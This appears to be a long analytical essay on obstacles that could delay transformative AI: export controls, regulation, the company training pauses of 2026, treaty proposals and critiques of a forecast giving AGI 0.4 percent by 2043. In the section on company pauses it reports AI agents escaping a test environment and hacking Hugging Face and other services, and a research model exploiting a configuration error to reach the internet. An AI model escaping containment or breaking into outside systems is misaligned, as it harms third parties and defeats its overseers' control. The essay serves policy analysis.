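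Public opposition will probably delay AI only briefly unless it spreads much further. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expects developers to abandon about 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 data centres now planned in the United States. Suppose again that the world's stock of AI chips would have tripled in a year. If a tenth of the new chips could not be installed, the stock would grow 2.8-fold, leaving developers about three weeks behind. If half could not be installed, the delay would be nearly four and a half months. The cancellations Ives expects should cause a delay of less than three weeks, because they affect only one country and some of the chips will go to other sites. Long bans in several large states could cause a longer delay, but most of it would come around 2029, when sites that now lack permits would have opened.

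## Laws, treaties and voluntary pauses

A county that refuses a data centre blocks every use of its chips, from running a shopping assistant to training the most capable model. National governments and AI companies can be more selective by keeping chips from a particular country, setting conditions for training or releasing a model, agreeing with other countries on a limit to training, or suspending their own work. By early December 2026, such measures had delayed the leading American developers by weeks, or a few months at most. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks, and a delay of years would probably require an agreement between them.

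### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the best AI chips to China, and it has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making machines. The US Department of Commerce enforces the American rules, and prosecutors pursue smugglers. The controls affect Chinese developers much as a funding shortage would. American developers lose nothing and may find chips easier to get. The controls therefore delay transformative AI only if a Chinese developer would have built it first, or if closer competition would have pushed American developers to work faster.

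Chinese companies have got around the controls by stockpiling chips before each tightening, buying models that Nvidia designed to fall just inside the limits, buying smuggled chips, and renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Washington has also loosened its rules. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington now licenses some sales of the more powerful H200.

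DeepSeek is often cited to argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls, and its engineers rewrote low-level software to compensate. But its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. Scarcity can hold a developer back even while making it more inventive. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

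Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of its American rival's compute, and both developers' compute grows fivefold a year. The Chinese developer is then a year behind. If it finds methods that get twice as much from each chip, the gap shrinks to about seven months. Once it publishes those methods, as DeepSeek did, the rival can adopt them and the gap returns to a year, but both developers are further along than they would have been. By making Chinese researchers use chips more efficiently, export controls may have slightly sped up AI everywhere else.

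China can also get around the export controls by making its own chips, but this is slower. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes without the most advanced Dutch machines, and China also lacks enough fast memory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Beijing has since pushed companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. The controls support this push by guaranteeing Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost. Over ten years, they could produce an independent Chinese chip industry, which would make the controls useless.

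After four years of controls, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls. Amodei wants to keep them, but such a short lead doesn't make them look very effective.

### Laws now in force

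A legislature can require tests, an audit or a licence before a developer trains or releases a model. These requirements delay the model by the time they take, plus the time needed to fix any problems they reveal. If a rule covers only release, the developer can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one, so the rule slows research indirectly, by postponing revenue.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which its developer has to assess and reduce. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand documents, test the model, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. At October's rate of sales, 3 percent of Anthropic's annual turnover would be about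 $2.4 billion.

But the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the Commission can only remove a model from the European market. A developer that dislikes the rules can launch elsewhere and continue its research while Europeans wait for the product. In 2024, Meta chose not to offer Europeans its models that could interpret images, because it found the regulation unpredictable.

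California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Neither state has given its officials a general power to hold back a model.

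There is no federal equivalent. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

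### The company pauses of 2026

In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping part of its training. Three more pauses followed at the two leading developers:

| Developer | What it stopped | Length |
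|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

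All four were partial. In August OpenAI kept working on products and smaller training runs but held back its largest planned run for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how long the delays were.

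The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause that the company says lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether 11 days were enough. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found further weaknesses, and they have not verified OpenAI's repairs.

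WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei moved the start of training from November to January to improve security and alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions), and will wait longer if he isn't satisfied by then. This pause, Anthropic's latest, did not follow an incident. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, a six-week delay now loses it as much progress as a three-month delay would have then.

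The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it would delay a training run by more than a month. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post accepts that Anthropic postponed something. It also notes that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Customers will notice a gap only when the postponed model would have been ready, probably well into 2027.

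In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise like this, and the pressure to do so is greatest when rivals are close.

Several companies could reduce that pressure by pausing together, but competition law may treat such an agreement as collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's point that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, a pause in 2027 might replace a delay that a shortage of money would have caused anyway, and adding the two would count the same months twice.

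### The call for a slower pace

In July, before their employers had asked for government help, 1,386 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement doesn't specify when anyone should use them.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with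 authoritarian states. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He has since announced a delay of about six weeks.

He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. On this view, a year-long pause would be more useful now than it would have been then.

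The four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they did not all mean the same thing. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would delay AI's economic effects but barely slow its development.

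Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down. Amodei answers that a leader can pull its rivals towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company racing to stay ahead also makes its rivals race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding. Under his proposal, officials could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold until its safety and security had caught up. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, with limited exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period.

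At today's pace, the waiting period would cause only a modest delay, because researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. It would slow runaway self-improvement much more. If each model needed 30 days to build a better one, there would be about 12 generations in a year. A 90-day wait before each generation would reduce that to three, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce it to eight. But the rule would have to apply to every leading developer, and someone would have to decide which work counts as safety research.

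OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours, proposing instead a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards at each level before moving up to the next. UA.News reports that they suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently. Altman and Brockman did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

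### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added that it needed watching. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but Trump could veto such a bill or a moratorium on data centres. A binding federal pause before January 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless an accident changes his mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated a 70 percent chance that regulation would not derail AGI by 2043.

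Chinese state media also criticized Amodei's plan. The Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making. That charge was easy to make because Amodei insists on keeping export controls, so he is asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep its lead in AI.

The US and Chinese governments nevertheless announced in late September a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing methods for testing advanced models. He said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military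 decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. None of these steps limits training, but a working incident channel could make a later limit easier, since each side would learn whether the other reports honestly.

If China does not join a pause, the United States can safely wait only as long as its lead lasts. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep their present pace, American companies could pause for that long before losing their lead. They might have somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. A one-year delay is about the longest the United States could manage alone, and two years is probably too long.

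Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even two years would be far too short, because researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as its lead allowed while trying to slow China down. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The two disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year of extra work would solve most of it, the United States could perhaps do without a treaty.

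### An international limit on training

MIRI has the most developed plan for such a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They would later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium lasting until scientists had good reason to be confident that resuming the work would not end in catastrophe. Reaching that point might take decades.

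Such a treaty would rely on monitoring chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Governments could register the chips, inspect the data centres that hold them and check what they are running. Each government would police its own companies, and the others could respond to a violation with sanctions or, in the extreme case, sabotage. MIRI concedes that the plan would be difficult to carry out and would postpone AI's benefits, and it rates the risk of locking in a bad political order as moderate.

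Past arms control gives some reason to think inspection could work. Under a 1991 treaty, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open to be counted by satellite. Chips are far easier to hide than bombers, though the largest data centres are not. Two countries could even lock away or destroy equal numbers of chips.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the largest runs that year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal run could match the models from those largest runs in just over four years. Algorithms would still improve if researchers couldn't test their ideas at scale, but more slowly. A limit on training also doesn't restrict the gains from using more compute when models run. Governments would have to lower the limit over time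 or restrict research on algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

### Technologies that people have declined to use

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people largely refrained from developing or using even though they offered someone a large advantage. The best-known examples include nuclear power and human cloning.

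For more than thirty years from the mid-1970s, American utilities ordered no nuclear reactors that they later completed. Strict rules and public opposition contributed, as did rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, but France came to rely on nuclear power for most of its electricity, and China is still building reactors. Restraint held for decades in some rich countries without stopping the technology worldwide. It has also weakened as electricity has become more valuable. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a reactor that its owner would restart at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident.

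Restraint over human cloning has been more complete. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Laws explain only part of this restraint, because the United States has no federal ban. Most scientists also think trying would be wrong and dangerous, hardly anyone would profit from a human clone, and no country fears that a rival will produce one first. In the related field of gene editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm by creating edited babies in 2018. China imprisoned him, and no open race to edit babies followed.

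The company pauses of 2026 look more like the pause of 1974, when biologists suspended some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and the work resumed. The pause delayed the work by a few months and led to better precautions.

AI resembles nuclear power more than cloning, because it has paying customers and governments see it as a source of national strength. But AI has fewer good substitutes than nuclear power. Countries could burn coal or gas instead of building reactors, whereas a company that goes without AI may lose business to one that uses it. Restraint is therefore likely to delay AI in some places without stopping it in others. However, the most advanced models come from a handful of companies in two countries, so restricting them would require agreement from far fewer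 governments than ending nuclear power would have.

### Catching up after a pause

A common objection to any pause is that developers can catch up quickly afterwards, because chipmaking and research on algorithms continue in the meantime. When a ban on larger training runs ends, developers can skip the models they would have trained in between and start a much larger run. They may end up with models as capable as they would have had without the ban, but with less time to notice problems along the way.

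How much they recover depends on what happens to the three trends behind effective compute: cheaper hardware, growing investment and better algorithms. If a two-year ban leaves all three at their past rates, nothing is lost once it ends. The table shows what happens if some of them slow down during the ban and then return to their old rates:

| During a two-year ban | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| All three trends continue | None |
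| Algorithms improve at half their usual exponential rate | 5 months |
| The same, and investment stops growing | 15 months |
| Investment stops growing and algorithms stop improving | 20 months |

Those who favour a pause reply that the first row is unrealistic. Investors would be reluctant to buy chips for training runs that the law forbids, and researchers use what they learn from each large model to train the next. A long moratorium might also come to seem normal, which would discourage speculative investment further. Governments could also limit chip production and, at the end, raise the ceiling in steps so that developers didn't jump to a far more capable model.

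The reply works better for a long ban than for a short one. Investors who expected training to resume in six months would keep buying chips, and developers could use them to serve customers until then. Longer bans also have this serious weakness, because developers can usually train models later on chips bought to serve customers. A ban that did not affect the market for existing AI products would probably fall between the second and third rows.

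A single company that delays a training run starts catching up almost immediately. If Anthropic's compute grows fivefold a year, a run that begins six weeks late can use about 20 percent more compute. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects have continued during the delay and will make up for part of it, though far from all of it.

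## Forecasts that give each obstacle a probability

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each of the main technical, social and political obstacles to advanced AI its own probability. Combined, these gave a 0.4 percent chance that what they called transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. They published every probability, so anyone can check the forecast or replace a number. The result is so low almost entirely because of the technical obstacles. The social and political obstacles would make much more difference to the forecast of someone who thought the technology would probably work.

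### A demanding definition

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest on the future of AI held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about the cost of human labor or less. They set the limit at $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. They also included physical jobs, so AGI by their definition requires robots.

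This is a higher bar than AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI that could outthink any scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not meet it, nor would one that could do every desk job but no plumbing. Answering critics in an online forum, Sanders said he and his co-author would have given higher odds to AI as smart as people, or to AI that doubled the world's output.

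One reader objected that the contest was really about the dangers of advanced AI, which could arise without low running costs or robots. Removing those two factors raises the estimate from 0.4 percent to about 4 percent, and also removing the expansion of chip and power production raises it to 9 percent. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to when AI might automate research or become dangerous.

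### The ten factors

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
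| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each probability to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The first five factors are technical and the other five are not:

Technical: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

Non-technical: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

Together: 0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.0040

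Removing every social and political obstacle would raise the estimate from 0.4 percent to only about 1.1 percent, while removing every technical obstacle would raise it to 38 percent.

### How they estimated the non-technical factors

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a 40 percent chance of a severe conflict and a 75 percent chance that such a conflict would derail AGI, which gives a 30 percent chance of derailment by war. Much of the reasoning concerns Taiwan. Ted Sanders, a co-author, expected the loss of TSMC to delay AGI by a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for production at Samsung, which would first have to get out of commitments to other customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs and fix early manufacturing faults. Replacing TSMC's full output would take new factories, which investors might hesitate to fund while the war could still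 spread.

They assumed a depression had about a 0.5 percent chance of starting each year, or roughly 10 percent over 20 years, and thought half of such depressions would derail AGI, which leaves a 95 percent chance of avoiding derailment. For pandemics, they multiplied two 95 percent chances to get about 90 percent. They expected natural pandemics to be less disruptive in a world on course for transformative AGI, but engineered ones to be more so.

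The other two figures are guesses. The 70 percent for regulation isn't based on a calculation like the one for war. The delay caused by AI itself refers to the possibility that a superintelligent but expensive system might warn people to slow down, for its own sake as well as theirs. A reader asked how this differed from regulation, since people would presumably act on the warning by passing laws. The question is fair, and counting the same delay under both headings would make the estimate too low.

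The guess about regulation affects the result as much as the more careful estimate for war. Some obstacles have no factor of their own. The factor for a general depression doesn't cover investors losing confidence in AI while the rest of the economy does well, which is closer to what happened in autumn 2026. That risk would have to be part of the 46 percent for chips and power. Sabotage by a rival state could count as war, but covert sabotage might never lead to war.

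### The trouble with multiplying ten numbers

Several critics accused the forecast of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number close to zero. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 80 percent for any stage will give an outcome that requires ten stages at most an 11 percent chance, whatever the subject. The same method can make events that happened look almost impossible.

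Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. The method fails when a stage isn't necessary, or when the forecaster doesn't fully imagine a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds, and said they had tried to avoid both errors. For example, they said their 46 percent estimate for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed a world already on course for AGI.

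Small biases still accumulate. If each chance of failure in the table were halved, so that a 60 percent chance of success became 80 and 90 became 95, the result would be 12 percent, thirty times the published 0.4 percent. Few people could defend 60 rather than 80 percent for the invention of an algorithm, so the exact published figure deserves little confidence.

The non-technical risks may also overlap. Sanders said that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent, and that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated each risk assuming the others did not occur. A reader replied that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seemed causally linked. Even if the five risks overlapped as much as possible, which would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38 percent to 70 percent, the final estimate would rise only to 0.7 percent.

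Regulation is harder to judge, because rapid technical progress could go with either more of it or less. A critic argued that strict regulation would slow both algorithms and chips, so if both had advanced quickly, there was probably little regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed instead that disruptive regulation would become more likely as AGI approached. Events in 2026 fit their assumption better so far, since more capable models have led to louder demands for limits, although neither the US nor the Chinese government has imposed any.

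### Obstacles that add time

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection. A war or expensive chips would make AGI harder to build without making it impossible, so he thought a forecaster should add up the difficulties rather than multiply the chances of avoiding each one. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. If each quantity is equally likely to fall above or below its own average, that chance is one half, but requiring all five to be above average gives 1 in 32.

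The same reasoning applies to delays. Suppose that each of five obstacles has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a three-year delay, and that the delays add up. The chance that none occurs is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The chance of meeting a 2043 deadline depends on when the technology would otherwise have been ready:

| Ready without obstacles | Delays needed to miss 2043 | Chance of being on time |
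|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 3 | 94% |
| 2039 | 2 | 74% |
| 2042 | 1 | 33% |

Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated the odds that a war or depression would not delay AGI past 2043, not the odds of avoiding such events. They had considered only the most severe events and assumed that a good share of those would do no lasting harm. This answers the crudest version of the objection. But he added that their derailment risks were high because they expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, leaving few years to absorb a delay. The 38 percent therefore depends on their technical pessimism, and a forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 cannot use it.

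### Order in time and order in logic

Another critic noticed that the forecast seemed to use two different orders of events. If the five technical steps have only a 1 percent chance of happening by 2043, any success by then will probably come just before the deadline. That would leave hardly any time for a war or depression to derail AGI afterwards, so a 62 percent chance of derailment would be far too high.

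Sanders replied that derailments come before AGI, so the calculation should start with the chance of building transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and multiply this by the chance that nothing does, given that the world is otherwise on course. This structure is coherent, and Ana used it in the imaginary forecast at the start.

The critic also said that some of the estimates assume AGI already exists, such as those that consider how it might help people create pandemics. Sanders said this was reasonable because ordinary AGI would arrive long before the cheap, robot-equipped kind. The dangers could then grow before costs fell. But this means the factors describe different scenarios, and multiplying them is valid only if the forecaster keeps those scenarios consistent.

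This problem affects the estimate for war most. The technical factors assume that companies have massively expanded chip production, probably in many countries, while the 30 percent chance of derailment by war relies heavily on Taiwan's current dominance in chipmaking. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the figure might be too high. Lowering it makes more sense for the 2040s than for the next few years, because TSMC may still have only about a fifth of its capacity outside Taiwan in 2028.

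A similar complaint about depressions makes little difference. A reader thought a severe depression much less likely in a world where AI already did a fifth of the work, and guessed that only one in ten would derail AGI, rather than one in two. With the original 10 percent chance of a depression, the lower guess would raise the chance that a depression doesn't derail AGI from 95 to 99 percent and leave the final estimate at about 0.4 percent.

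### Events that speed AI up

The table has five factors for events that could delay AGI and none for events that could bring it forward. The critic who raised the question of timing proposed adding "rerailments", events as extreme as derailments that put a slow-moving world back on course. Possible rerailments include an international race, rapid economic growth that greatly increases AI funding, and an expensive AGI that makes the missing scientific discoveries itself.

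If each of the three rerailments has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. The overall forecast then rises from 0.4 to a little over 14 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, the forecast is still about 3 percent. The effect is so large because, on the published numbers, the world is off course 99 percent of the time, so rerailments have far more cases to act on than derailments, which can spoil only the remaining 1 percent.

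The critic's percentages are no better supported than the ones they were meant to correct. A world that has departed from its expected course may also be decades behind, and no race would make up that much time. Still, Sanders accepted that the forecast included no explicit probability for these scenarios and that adding one would be very reasonable. This is the most damaging objection to the claim of less than 1 percent, because it requires only a small chance of a large surprise, not optimism about the technical factors.

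### Technical assumptions under strain

The 40 percent for fast learning reflected a worry that AI would have to learn many jobs from slow and expensive real-world experience. The main example was self-driving cars, which were still taking longer to learn to drive than teenagers do, after billions of dollars of investment. Christiano replied that developers can run thousands of copies at once, and expected this to shorten training at least tenfold.

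AI has since improved quickly at software tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the length of software tasks AI can do has grown on or somewhat above trend, and treats this as evidence against an early levelling-off. METR's figures for 2026 show even faster growth. But Sanders had said that training would be fast for tasks that a computer can simulate and score, such as Go, and programming and mathematics come close to this. The recent results therefore make 40 percent look too low for desk work, but they are much weaker evidence about physical jobs.

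The 16 percent probability for running costs has held up less well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the brain to a computer performing 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Christiano pointed out that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. If driving takes a tenth of the brain's capacity, then by their comparison it should need at least 10¹⁹, or 10¹⁶ if software were a thousand times more efficient than the brain. Sanders called the argument excellent, but thought the cars of 2023 still handled unfamiliar situations too poorly to settle the matter. He said lowering the estimate of the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this probability. On its own, that would raise the final result only to between 0.7 and 0.9 percent.

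Falling prices are a stronger reason to revise the factor. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the compute cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year even without growth in investment. At that rate, a system that cost $1,600 an hour when it first worked would cost $25 three years later. The price limit would then delay transformative AGI by a few years, but would prevent it from arriving by 2043 only if the first expensive version appeared shortly before then.

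Training such a system could still take far more compute than anyone has now. In the discussion, Sanders used 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations as an example of what early AGI might require. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the bottom of his range in about 2031 and the top in about 2039. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, but better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

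Sanders thought his main disagreement with Christiano was about how much AI would speed up its own development. He imagined that automating half the work at OpenAI would let its roughly 400 employees at the time do the work of 800. He considered this useful but not path-breaking, because experiments would still need chips. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic close to the one he imagined, though it came within about three years.

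Together, these developments justify higher technical odds, though not any particular number. The table shows what happens if the non-technical factors stay as published:

| Technical factors | Without non-technical obstacles | With them |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Algorithms, learning and running cost at 90% each | 20% | 8% |
| All five at 90% | 59% | 22% |

War, regulation and the other obstacles lower the forecast by less than one percentage point in the first row and by 37 points in the last. As confidence in the technology grows, disagreement about the obstacles accounts for more of the disagreement about the forecast.

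### Less time for things to go wrong

The last row probably exaggerates the cost, because better technical odds usually mean an earlier arrival, which leaves less time for a disaster. A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, if it has not happened yet. At a constant rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one such event is:

Over 3 years: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

Over 17 years: 1 − 0.98¹⁷ = 29%

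Someone who expects transformative AI in late 2029 therefore faces about a fifth of the risk faced by someone who expects it in 2043, even if they agree on how dangerous the world is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say of their own forecast that these risks would be much smaller if AGI arrived within five or ten years.

The forecast gives a 40 percent chance of a severe war over 20 years. Spread evenly, that is about 2.5 percent a year, or a little over 7 percent in three years. If all five derailment risks were spread evenly, the chance of avoiding them all would be 86 percent over three years, compared with 38 percent over the full 20.

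That figure is probably too high, because the risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Governments have more reason to regulate AI, sabotage it or fight over it as it becomes more powerful, so rapid progress toward AGI could concentrate much of the risk in a few years. But the annual risk would have to reach about 11 percent for three years to carry as much risk as 17 years at 2 percent. US officials considered the years before 2028 relatively safe from an invasion of Taiwan.

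### When a three-year delay matters

Whether a war counts as a derailment depends on the forecast's deadline. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2031 and a three-year war delays it to 2034, a forecast of "by 2032" is wrong, but a forecast of "by 2043" is still right.

Suppose that, without a disruption, AI is certain to arrive by the end of 2043 and is equally likely to arrive in any of the 17 years from 2027. A three-year delay that begins before AI arrives would push it past 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last three years, which has a 3 in 17 (18 percent) chance. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the last five years, the chance is 60 percent. Sanders was reasoning along similar lines when he said that losing TSMC for a few years might have even odds of pushing AGI past 2043, provided AGI was due in the last five or ten years of the period.

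A short delay barely changes the odds that AI will arrive by a fixed date. Delaney gave about a one-in-four chance that threats of sabotage would slow AI by at least six months. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time over 17 years, a delay of exactly six months would push it past the 2043 deadline about 3 percent of the time. A one-in-four chance of that delay would therefore lower the odds of AI by 2043 by less than one percentage point. The delay could still matter a great deal to people who needed those six months to prepare.

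Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 percent. Their probabilities for the non-technical factors multiply to 72 percent, which implies about 57 percent for the technical ones. They thought derailment was less likely by 2100 than by 2043, despite the 57 extra years in which wars, depressions and pandemics could occur, because AI developers would usually have time to recover. Most of the 28 percent chance of derailment presumably comes from disruptions that last for decades, or that happen when AGI was already going to arrive late in the century.

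## Forecasts that leave the obstacles out or fold them in

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned separate probabilities to war and regulation, but most forecasters publish only a date. Whether that date allows for such obstacles depends on the exact question, and sometimes on an unstated condition. The best-known forecasts also define advanced AI differently, so two of them can be ten years apart even if the forecasters agree about how quickly the technology is improving.

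### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of reaching this point by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, "if science continues undisrupted". The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

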